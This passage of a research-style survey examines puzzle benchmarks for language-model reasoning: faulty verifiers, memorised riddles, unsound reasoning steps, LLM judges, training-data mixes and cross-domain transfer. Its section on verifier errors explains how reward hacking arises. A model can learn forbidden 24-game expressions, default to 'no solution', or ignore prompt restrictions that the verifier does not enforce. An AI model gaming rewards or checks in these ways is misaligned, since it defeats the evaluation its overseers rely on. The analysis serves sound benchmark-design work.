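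The researchers compared models trained on the original data with models trained on the corrected data. They recalculated the first group's scores to match the corrected mix of puzzle families, but did not retest those models on the corrected puzzles with the corrected verifiers. They therefore call the comparison approximate. A difference between the two groups could come from better training, a fairer test, or both, so the comparison can't show how much the faults harmed the models' reasoning.

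Enigmata may not be typical, since AutoLogi's verifiers disagreed with human markers on only about 3% of responses. But the two figures measure different things, because a puzzle family's verifier can be faulty and still mark most responses correctly.

### What each error does to a score and to a model

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts a share $a$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones. The measured score is

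$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

A model that solved every magic square and used negative entries as often as the reference answers did would score 51.2% under the faulty verifier. Errors can also rank models in the wrong order. In Minesweeper, a model that found extra mines could lose marks that a less thorough model kept. In the fifteen puzzle, a model that solved 60% of the solvable boards but never recognised an unsolvable one would score 29%, well below a model that always answered "no solution".

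Training depends on the difference in average reward between a correct answer and a wrong one, which is $(1-b)-a$. Random errors shrink this difference, but correct answers still earn more on average as long as $a+b$ is less than 1. Each of Enigmata's errors, however, affected a particular kind of answer, so they were not random. A model trained on the faulty magic-square verifier would learn to avoid negative numbers, and no correct attempt could earn a reward on a square that needed them.

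When a verifier accepts invalid answers, a model can earn a high score in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In the 24 game, for example, (3 + 1) × (3 + 3) is a valid solution for the numbers 1, 3, 3 and 3. The expression 3³ − 3 × 1 also equals 24, but it uses a power, which the rules forbid. If the verifier accepts answers like the second one, and the model finds them more easily than valid ones, training will make them more common.

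The unsolvable boards could also leave a model stuck answering "no solution" to every board. All its attempts at an unsolvable board would then earn 1 and all its attempts at a solvable board would earn 0, so it would learn nothing from either.

The Countdown prompt included a restriction that the verifier did not enforce. This made the search harder for a model that followed the prompt, and some puzzles may have had no solution under the restriction. A model that ignored it could earn the same reward more easily, so training could teach the model to follow instructions less closely.

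Two easy tests would have caught several of these faults: running each verifier on its own reference answers, as Yang and colleagues did for TRON, and scoring a program that gives the same answer to every puzzle.

Mathematics and code have similar problems. A mistake in a mathematics answer key makes the verifier reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. Even with a correct key, the verifier can reject a right answer if it doesn't recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Code tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass. A test that expects one particular output can also fail a correct program when the task allows several. The audit's researchers also excluded 2 of the 57 development tasks in AppWorld, where models write code to operate simulated apps, because the task definitions had bugs.

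One advantage of puzzles is that a short list of rules can fully define a correct answer, which a finite set of code tests usually can't do. But a mistake in a puzzle generator or verifier can affect thousands of puzzles at once, rather than the single question affected by a mistake in an answer key.

### Puzzles the model already knows

Even with a perfect verifier, a score can mislead if the model remembers the answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 altered versions of 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles. The altered versions have different answers from the originals and were often meant to be trivial.

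One of these puzzles is based on a riddle about a dog that crosses a river without getting wet or using a bridge. The usual answer is that the river was frozen. In the altered version, it is a hot day with heavy rain, the dog's owner is soaked, and the dog arrives without any wet fur. The solver must decide whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The correct answer is that the dog is bald, because a river wouldn't be frozen on a hot day and a bald dog has no fur to get wet.

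The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores now mainly show how much altering the puzzles can lower a model's score. Reasoning at length already helped then. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed.

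Recall of memorised answers probably explains much of the fall, since the alterations were meant to make the puzzles easy, but it may not explain all of it. Some riddles are open-ended, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had to reword puzzles when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 49.7%, more than GPT-4o. Qwen may have memorised fewer stock answers, but the comparison is weak because people marked GPT-4o's answers and a language model marked Qwen's.

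A model can't have memorised the answer to a freshly generated Sudoku, but it may still have learned a great deal about the game from books and websites that explain the standard techniques. A fresh grid therefore mostly tests how well the model applies those techniques, and is a weaker test of whether it could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle. Similarly, the faulty Light Up prompt left out a rule that a model could supply only if it already knew the game.

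Knowing Sudoku techniques is part of the skill if the score is meant to measure whether a model can solve Sudoku. But if the score is meant to measure reasoning in general, it is better to change the rules as well as the numbers, so that the usual method no longer works.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) leaves out Sudoku and similar puzzles because simple algorithms solve them. It uses abstract logic problems whose symbols have no meaning outside the problem. Knowledge of a particular puzzle therefore helps a model less, though the model may still have practised formal logic.

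### Right answers from unsound steps

Most puzzle verifiers check only the final answer, so a model can make an unjustified deduction, happen to be right, and get full marks. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such steps in long chains of thought. A language model first labels each step by what it does, such as deriving a fact, making an assumption or checking a result. An ordinary program then follows the steps, records what the model has established, and checks whether each new result is consistent with the rules and the earlier results. It can also determine whether a correct solution is still possible.

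Li and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on zebra puzzles, the 24 game and PlanBench, which contains planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. They counted an answer as depending on an unsound step if that step was part of the line of reasoning that led to the answer.

| Task | Correct answers resting on an unsound step | Wrong answers resting on an unsound step |
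|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 15% | 35% |
| 24 game | 1% | 65% |
| PlanBench | 13% | 79% |

The figure for correct answers in the 24 game is probably low because the answer is an expression that contains the whole calculation, so an arithmetic error usually makes the answer wrong. A finished zebra grid, by contrast, doesn't show how the model filled it in. In PlanBench, the verifier carries out the plan, but a model can misjudge a block's position along the way and still write a plan that works.

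The model's own checks caught few of these errors. On zebra puzzles, it never rechecked 59% of its unsound steps. At its first recheck, it wrongly approved another 36% and caught the remaining 5%. It caught more on the 24 game (24%) and PlanBench (31%).

A final-answer score can also miss correct solutions. In 18% of the responses that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of space, the model had found a complete, correct solution but didn't submit it.

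These figures are estimates, because a language model labels the steps. Four human experts agreed with 78% of its "unsound" labels. Li and colleagues also tuned the labelling to the Qwen3 family, so it would need new tests before anyone could rely on it for other models. Still, unsound steps matter for training, because rewarding a correct zebra grid also reinforces any lucky guess that led to it.

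Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, also broke chains of thought into individual claims. A program checked the claims against the puzzle, and a language model identified which claims each chain of thought used to reach others. Together these form a graph with claims as points and inferences as links. Their detailed analysis used Tents, a grid puzzle about placing tents beside trees.

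They then measured how closely the reasoning concentrated on the solution. Picture a fixed amount of flow that starts at the claims with no premises and divides equally wherever a claim leads to several others. The measure, which they call efficiency, is

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph, $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that state the full solution, and $H$ is the entropy of the flow, which measures how widely it spreads. Suppose a chain has 100 claims and 10 are enough to state the solution. The efficiency is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 100 claims, about 0.52 if it spreads evenly over 30, and 1 if it spreads evenly over only 10.

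Two chains from the same model could solve the same puzzle with very different efficiencies. Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with chain length ($r = -0.05$) and moderately correlated with the share of claims that were correct ($r = 0.33$). Longer chains mostly contained more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution. On Tents, failed attempts were less than half as efficient as successful ones.

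Efficiency doesn't measure soundness, because a model can make many true but unnecessary claims. The links in the graph are also less certain than the claims. When Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 inferences by hand, they judged 75.5% fully correct, counting even one missing premise as an error. The method needs a visible chain of thought, so they used it only on open models.

Another approach is to make the model submit its reasoning as the answer. In ProofGrid, a benchmark from Arkoudas and Batzoglou, models write proofs in a small formal language and a program checks every inference, so an answer that rests on an unsound step can't pass. The checker tolerates minor slips in notation and reports the first real error, so it can separate a bad argument from bad formatting.

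Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models, including the strongest they tested, often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when asked about it on its own. Some errors therefore came from failing to apply a logical rule in the middle of a long argument, even though the model could apply it in isolation. A test of isolated inferences would miss these errors.

### Puzzles that no rule can check

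A program can't use a list of rules to check whether a response captures the point of a riddle. For Puzzling-Bench, Sharma and colleagues relied on the people who wrote the puzzles. They took puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a forum where the person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks the correct reply, and kept only those with an accepted reply.

A program first compares the model's answer with a short reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization or "forty-two" for "42". If they don't match, Claude Opus 4.8 sees the puzzle, the reference answer and the full accepted reply, and decides whether the model's answer is equivalent. The program alone caught only 45% to 60% of the answers finally counted as correct, so every score depends heavily on Claude's judgment.

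Two other judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, marked the same answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of them, and changing the judge moved no model's score by more than 1.6 points. The researchers found no sign that judges favoured models from their own company. Weaker judges were much less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

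The three judges could agree and still be wrong, because they all saw the same reference answer and could misread an unusual response in the same way. The researchers initially used the first hidden passage of each accepted reply as the reference answer, but this was sometimes a step in the reasoning instead of the solution. They then had a language model extract the answers for the puzzles used in testing. Of 50 extracted answers that people reviewed, 46 were correct, 2 contained extra text and 2 could not be confirmed. Using these better references changed scores by up to 2.8 points, more than switching among the three strong judges did. About 5% of puzzles may also have more than one valid answer, but the benchmark accepts only one.

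Leaving out unfinished attempts can also distort scores. The researchers stopped any attempt that reached 600 seconds and left it out of the score. When they ran some of these attempts again, Grok 4.7's score fell from 55.0% to 50.6%, because models tend to run out of time on the puzzles that are hardest for them.

The table shows the main results, with scores for the oldest and newest puzzles. The last column shows whether the newest puzzles appeared after the model's training cutoff.

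| Model | All 255 puzzles | Posted by 2020 | Posted in May or June 2026 | Newest puzzles after cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% | not all |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% | yes |
| GPT-5.6 | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | not all |
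| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | not all |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% | yes |

These scores include 40 puzzles, out of 255, to which the puzzles' authors had added hints. Without the hints, GPT-6.1's score on those puzzles fell from 55.3% to 44.7%.

Every model did worse on the newest puzzles, as would be expected if the models remembered some of the older answers. But only 56 of the puzzles are that recent, and the drop is more than twice its standard error only for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The training periods of Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 overlap with the dates of the newest puzzles, so of these three models, only Sonnet 5 allows a clean comparison.

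Newer puzzles may also be harder. In a larger run, Sonnet 5 scored 52.6% on puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% on puzzles from 2021 to 2024. Both groups appeared before its training cutoff, so its score was already falling on puzzles it could have seen in training.

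## Which kinds of reasoning do mathematics and code leave out?

A correct verifier and fresh puzzles make a score accurate, but the score still covers only the kind of problem in the test. Many researchers who build puzzle environments argue that open research has relied on too few kinds. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Open training and testing centre on mathematics and code.
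2. Other reasoning, such as planning, constraint satisfaction and scientific inference, makes different demands.
3. So high scores in mathematics and code don't show that a model reasons well in general.

### Who makes the argument

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that most work on reinforcement learning for reasoning trains and evaluates models "exclusively on math and code domains". They argue that conclusions from this work may not hold in other domains, including conclusions about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only brings out what a model already knows. They also argue that the trained models do well only in the domains they were trained on. In response, they built GURU, a collection of training problems from six domains.

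Liu and colleagues built SynLogic on the hypothesis that logic is "a fundamental building block of reasoning". They add that puzzles such as Sudoku often require trial and backtracking, which resembles the way DeepSeek's model learned to stop and reconsider. *Enigmata* stresses variety instead, because different puzzles require different thinking skills.

These reasons partly conflict. If logic underlies all reasoning, a model that excels at mathematics should already have a good deal of it. If every puzzle needs its own skill, any set of puzzles will leave gaps, just as mathematics does. The argument works only if skills are separate enough for mathematics to miss some of them, yet shared enough for puzzles to be worth practising. *Enigmata* trains on equal amounts of puzzles and mathematics, on the grounds that mathematics brings out diverse patterns of reasoning.

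### Counting the training data

GURU is a good test of the first premise because its builders set out to widen coverage. Of its 91,900 final examples, 54,400 are mathematics and 18,100 are code, which together make up 79%. It also has 6,300 logic examples, 6,100 questions about tables, 3,700 simulation problems and 3,600 science questions. In the simulation problems, a model must predict a program's output, or infer its input, without running it. Counting them as code raises the combined share to 83%.

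The imbalance arose when the researchers were selecting problems. Cheng and colleagues started with 232,000 science questions and 227,000 simulation problems, against 162,000 in mathematics. They removed duplicates and faulty problems, kept only samples of some large sets, and dropped problems that were too easy or that a strong model never solved. About a third of the mathematics problems remained, compared with under 2% of the science and simulation problems. Science lost so many partly because its answers are open-ended. A small language model had to judge them, so the researchers filtered more strictly to limit the noise.

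The small share of logic, by contrast, was partly a choice. The researchers generated three of the logic tasks themselves (zebra puzzles, puzzles about ordering up to 50 objects, and searches through a network of facts) and could have produced many more.

Two later training mixtures from companies look different. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming model from the software company JetBrains, with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons at length first. JetBrains trained both on a mixture that includes 35,000 problems from Reasoning Gym. The chip company NVIDIA released the reinforcement learning data for its model Nemotron-3-Nano. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* lists seven subsets of that data, none of them puzzles.

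| Training mixture | Problems | Mathematics | Code | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GURU | 91,900 | 59% | 20% | 7% |
| Mellum 2, Instruct | 260,500 | 23% | 22% | 13% |
| Mellum 2, Thinking | 259,000 | 28% | 22% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 93,244 | 24% | about 8% | none |

The 8% is a rough estimate based on a test set drawn from NVIDIA's data, in which 39 of 512 problems are programming tasks. Most of the rest of NVIDIA's data is multiple-choice science, instruction following, and producing data in a required format. NVIDIA's data are therefore less concentrated on mathematics and code than GURU, but they contain no puzzles. Mellum 2's other half is also largely tool use and instruction following, with a small set of calendar-scheduling tasks. Broader training data don't necessarily include much planning or scientific inference.

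These shares describe the problems available for training, but the mix a model trains on can differ. The Thinking version of Mellum 2 trained for 100 steps of 256 problems, or 25,600 in total, about a tenth of those available. If these were sampled in proportion to the shares, about 3,500 came from Reasoning Gym. The shares also exclude pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Over the three phases of Mellum 2's pre-training, code rose from 23% to 59% of the data and mathematics from 6% to 18%.

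The first premise therefore describes open reinforcement learning research in early 2025 fairly well, but it is less accurate for these companies' data mixtures and for DeepSeek's own data.

### Counting the benchmarks

There are many benchmarks outside mathematics and code. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 283 of them and judged logical reasoning to be the most mature and crowded area of reasoning tests. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) lists several for planning, including PlanBench and Natural Plan, in which a model arranges trips, meetings and calendars.

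But companies don't have to use them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported in official results up to August 2025. They sorted these into seven types:

- commonsense and logical reasoning
- mathematics
- reasoning with images and other media
- programming
- reading comprehension
- general knowledge
- abilities specific to language models, such as tool use and safety

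Planning, constraint satisfaction and scientific inference don't appear as types. The companies may still have tested them, because a planning test could be classified under logic or tool use. After 2023, the companies adopted many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and multimedia, but none in commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses of coding and tools may have influenced these choices.

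*OckBench* (2025), which measures how many tokens models use on a problem, covers mathematics, software engineering and science to give "broad coverage of reasoning modalities". Its science problems come from question sets such as GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice exam. A model can get full marks on such an exam without choosing an experiment, so the exam leaves out most of scientific inference.

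Kojic and colleagues included 35,000 puzzles in Mellum 2's training, but they didn't test the finished model on any puzzle benchmark. They tested it on coding, tool use, mathematics, knowledge, conversation and safety, so their published results can't show what the puzzles contributed.

### What the other domains demand

The second premise is that planning, constraint satisfaction and scientific inference require something that mathematics and code don't. Four demands help make this concrete. A solver may have to search by trying an option, finding a contradiction and going back. It may have to track a state, such as the position of every tile after 30 moves. It may have to choose what to observe, because the necessary information isn't given. And it may have to allow for an opponent who is trying to win. The table roughly compares these demands for typical problems in each domain.

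| Demand | Mathematics | Code | Planning | Constraint satisfaction | Scientific inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with backtracking | often | often | usually | usually | often, among hypotheses |
| Tracking a state over many moves | sometimes | often, in tracing a program | always | sometimes, as a grid fills up | sometimes |
| Choosing what to observe | rarely | rarely in contests, often in debugging | only if something is hidden | rarely | always |
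| Allowing for an opponent | rarely | rarely | only in games | rarely | rarely |

Mathematics and code both seem to include search and tracking. A competition problem in combinatorics can require a long analysis of cases, and a programmer has to follow how variables change as a program runs. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests the same five behaviours in mathematics, physics, code and tasks that involve little reasoning. These include enumeration (working through possibilities) and simulation. The benchmark's designers found at least 50 suitable examples of each in every domain, so neither is limited to puzzles.

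The premise looks stronger for choosing what to observe. A competition problem supplies all the necessary information, while a scientist has to decide which test would distinguish between two explanations. Debugging comes closer to this, because a programmer guesses at the cause of a fault, picks an input that would expose it, and revises the guess after seeing the result. Mellum 2's training included debugging tasks and records of agents working through whole code repositories. As training on code moves from contest problems to this kind of work, it gives models more practice in choosing what to observe.

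Many puzzle suites also leave out the demands missing from mathematics and code. Enigmata has ten tasks on grids, eight on sequences of steps, seven on search, four on graphs, three on logic, and two each on arithmetic and codes. Its search category includes Minesweeper and tic-tac-toe, and its designers say the tasks in this category emphasise planning and reasoning under uncertainty. However, the model responds only once, so it can't uncover a square in Minesweeper or respond to an opponent's move in tic-tac-toe. The suite therefore mostly exercises search and tracking, the two demands that mathematics and code already share. To practise the other two, a model needs an environment that responds to its actions. Ni and colleagues name the lack of tests in changing environments as one of three main weaknesses of current benchmarks.

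### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

If each kind of reasoning were a separate skill, a model's score in one would reveal little about its score in another. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme possibilities. In the first, every benchmark measures its own ability:

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda_{kj} f_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj}, \qquad \text{Cov}(f_{ik}, f_{ik'}) = 0 \text{ for } k \neq k'$$

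Here $y_{ikj}$ is the result of model $i$ on question $j$ of benchmark $k$, and $f_{ik}$ is the model's ability on that benchmark. The loading $\lambda_{kj}$ measures how strongly the question depends on the ability, and $\epsilon_{ikj}$ is whatever the ability doesn't explain. The abilities are uncorrelated, so skill in mathematics would give no hint of skill in planning. At the other extreme, a single general ability $g_i$ explains everything that the benchmarks have in common:

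$$y_{ikj} = \lambda_{kj} g_i + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

Most of the published results are much closer to the second. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so any two of these should correlate at 0.58 or more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks.

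This is evidence against treating the skills as unrelated, but it tests the coverage argument less directly than it seems to. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but not planning or puzzles, so the result mostly shows that scores in the well-covered domains are correlated. One exception is the correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, although that number may be based on as few as five models.

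The correlations also don't show that one skill produces another. If every company trains each new model on more mathematics and, separately, on more planning problems, scores in both will rise together even if neither kind of practice helps with the other. Increases in model size could also make scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three partly separate factors in language-model scores: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. To separate these explanations, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in another, as Cheng and colleagues did with GURU.

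A general ability can also exist alongside narrower ones, as research on human intelligence has found. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but psychologists also divide reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note. The same review gives average correlations between language-model tests of 0.56 in one study and 0.73 in another. Squaring these shows that a score on one test accounts for about 31% or 53% of the variation in another, so much of the variation could still come from particular strengths and weaknesses.

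Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such differences by giving ten models three tests from neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, the solver completes a grid of abstract patterns. In the second test, the solver searches for tokens hidden in boxes, which is fairly close to tracking a state. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the solver must infer a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes, which is fairly close to scientific inference. Models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, so models that did well on one set generally did well on the other.

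Raven's matrices presented as images were the exception. Scores on them correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles. This looks like a separate abstract reasoning skill, but the samples are tiny. The 0.87 comes from six models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval around 0.09 would run from about −0.57 to 0.68. Difficulty with vision is another possible explanation, because the best models matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests and did worse with images.

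So a high mathematics score is some evidence that a model will also do well elsewhere, which contradicts the strongest form of the coverage argument. But it can't replace a test of planning or scientific inference, especially when we want to know how well the model does, not just how it ranks against others.

### Objections and replies

Mathematics and code already contain search and constraints, but puzzles aren't redundant, because they can require a model to carry out a long search itself. To solve Sudoku in a programming contest, a model has to understand search, but it can write a short backtracking routine and leave thousands of steps to the computer. Competition mathematics does require the model to work through the steps itself, but its problems often reward an insight that avoids a long search. Solving a hard Sudoku in text relies on the same principle as the backtracking routine,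 but the model has to keep track of many failed branches.

Another objection is that a model that can write code can also call a solver, so it doesn't need to search for the solution itself. *Enigmata* answers, much as Zeng and colleagues did, that such tools "do not directly enhance the model's internal reasoning". That matters for training and testing, but not to someone who just needs the puzzle solved. Even with a solver, someone still has to turn a hospital's needs into exact constraints before a program can find a rota, and a solver given incomplete data won't collect the rest. The objection is therefore strongest for constraint satisfaction and planning with known rules, and weakest for scientific inference.

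The coverage argument also rests on published data, and leading laboratories may train on far more than they publish. Some appear to use puzzles. ByteDance added Enigmata's puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger model than the one in Enigmata's main experiments, and most of the SynLogic team works at MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. Cheng and colleagues limit their complaint to open work, and they begin by crediting OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with strong results "across diverse domains". Commercial models are poor evidence either way because their training data is secret. If one of them solves hard planning problems, nobody outside the company can tell whether the skill carried over from mathematics or came from practice with planning, so the question has to be tested on models whose training data is known.

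Finally, puzzles, like mathematics and code, leave out most real work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, against all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It concludes that agent development is "programming-centric" and poorly matched to where people work and where economic value lies. Adding Sudoku and sliding tiles would make the benchmarks more varied but not much closer to nursing, sales or management.

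Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, take this criticism further and object to any benchmark made of problems that people have already solved. Their alternative is an environment based on a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight processors. A model proposes changes to the training program, the environment runs them, and the score is the training time. In August 2025, a system using o3 tried about 900 programs and cut the record from 175.2 seconds to 172.7. This task is closer to scientific work than a puzzle is, because the model proposes an idea, tests it and tries again, and nobody knows the best answer in advance.

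It also takes far more computing time to check. If each of the 900 programs had run for about 175 seconds, the trials would have occupied an eight-processor machine for around 44 hours, while a verifier can mark 900 Sudokus almost instantly. Jin and colleagues also had to fix the data and the measure of error so that programs couldn't cheat by changing them. Puzzles can't replace research of this kind, but they let an experimenter vary one demand at a time and repeat the test thousands of times.

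## Does skill in mathematics and code carry over to puzzles?

Researchers test how far skill carries over between subjects by training copies of one model on a single subject each and giving every copy the same tests. In most of these experiments, training on mathematics and code raised puzzle scores a little, and training on the puzzles themselves raised them far more. Puzzle training sometimes raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured it.

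### Training on one subject at a time

Cheng and colleagues drew 3,000 examples from each of GURU's six domains. They trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on one domain at a time, and also on all 18,000 examples together. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose clearly even when the models were trained on a different domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only with training in the same domain, although the larger model made modest gains on tables from training in other domains.

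Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores mostly on the easier tests. The gains were much smaller on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, and close to zero on the ARC-AGI pattern puzzles. Harder training problems didn't carry over better either. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a general mix of mathematics problems with a harder selection, the 7B model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

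Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base in *When Domains Interact*. They used 5,000 examples each of mathematics, multiple-choice science, knights-and-knaves puzzles, and Enigmata puzzles. The first row of the table gives the range of starting scores across the four training runs.

| Trained on | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Knights and knaves | Enigmata |
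|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Knights and knaves | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Enigmata | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Training on mathematics raised the knights-and-knaves score from 21.3% to 30.3% and the Enigmata score from 2.1% to 5.9%. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the MATH500 score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 25.7 points gained from training on mathematics.

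Practice on one puzzle set also did little for performance on the other. Practice on Enigmata's many kinds of puzzle left the knights-and-knaves score only slightly higher than practice on mathematics did. Doing well on each puzzle set mostly required practice on that set, so the results don't show a divide between mathematics and puzzles. They also count against the idea that training on a few puzzles will supply the reasoning that mathematics leaves out.

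The scores of 97.7% and 29.0% also make training on puzzles look more effective than it is, because the test puzzles came from the same source as the training puzzles. A model can learn the usual wording, the answer format and the tricks that work on one generator's puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 32B model on all of GURU and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, two models of the same size whose reinforcement learning had concentrated on mathematics. On HiTab, a table benchmark whose training questions are in GURU, their model scored 82.0%, compared with 63.3% for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 69.0% for SimpleRL. On FinQA, a benchmark of financial tables that GURU doesn't draw on, the scores were 46.1%, 45.2% and 45.4%. At 7B, both mathematics models did slightly better than GURU's on FinQA. The lead was only 2.5 points on the other table benchmark in GURU, but the large lead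 on HiTab seems to reflect practice with that dataset more than a general skill with tables.

### Better reasoning or better-formatted answers?

In the same comparison, the GURU model scored 45.2% on zebra puzzles while the two 32B mathematics models scored 0.5% and 1.2%, which looks like overwhelming evidence against transfer.

Those last two scores are suspiciously low for a test that gives partial credit. GURU's generator makes zebra puzzles with up to 15 positions. If the score counts correct entries, even a random arrangement of a 15-position puzzle would earn about 7% on average. A score near 1% suggests that the models mostly failed to return a grid the verifier could read, perhaps because they used the wrong format or ran out of space. They may also have been poor at zebra puzzles, but we can't tell how poor from these scores.

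In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide a way to estimate the effect of format. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruct model, which has also been trained to follow instructions. These are their results for 10,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 programming problems and 7,800 puzzles.

| Training | Base: knights and knaves | Base: zebra | Instruct: knights and knaves | Instruct: zebra |
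|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 26.7% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| Code | 13.9% | 31.2% | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| Puzzles | 89.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% | 36.6% |

Training on code raised the base model's score on zebra puzzles from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruct model started at almost exactly 31.2% and gained less than a point from training on code. The base model probably learned to give a complete answer in a usable form, rather than to solve zebra puzzles. Results from the base model alone would make code seem to transfer very well to zebra puzzles.

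A model can also fail to show a skill it has because the prompt format differs from the one used in training. After training on knights and knaves alone, the base model scored 30.7% on zebra puzzles with the training template and 0.6% with a different template.

The zebra column for the instruct model is probably the fairest comparison in the table, because that model could already answer in the right format and the test puzzles came from a different source than the training puzzles. Training on puzzles raised the score by 5.1 points, training on code raised it by 0.6, and training on mathematics lowered it by 1.8. The order is the same as in the other experiments, but the differences are far smaller. Puzzle training might have helped more with better material, since only 2,400 of the training puzzles were logic grids and all of those were easy. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles alone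 cut the instruct model's zebra score to 17.9%.

Format problems also weaken some of the best evidence for transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The model's score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%.

They also trained copies of the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions written without extended thinking. Its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, compared with 53.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Yet its score on ACPBench, which tests planning, rose by 59 points to 69.3%. Such a small improvement in mathematics can't explain much of that gain. The base model could probably answer many of the planning questions already, and either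 kind of training was enough to make it give those answers.

This also affects the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

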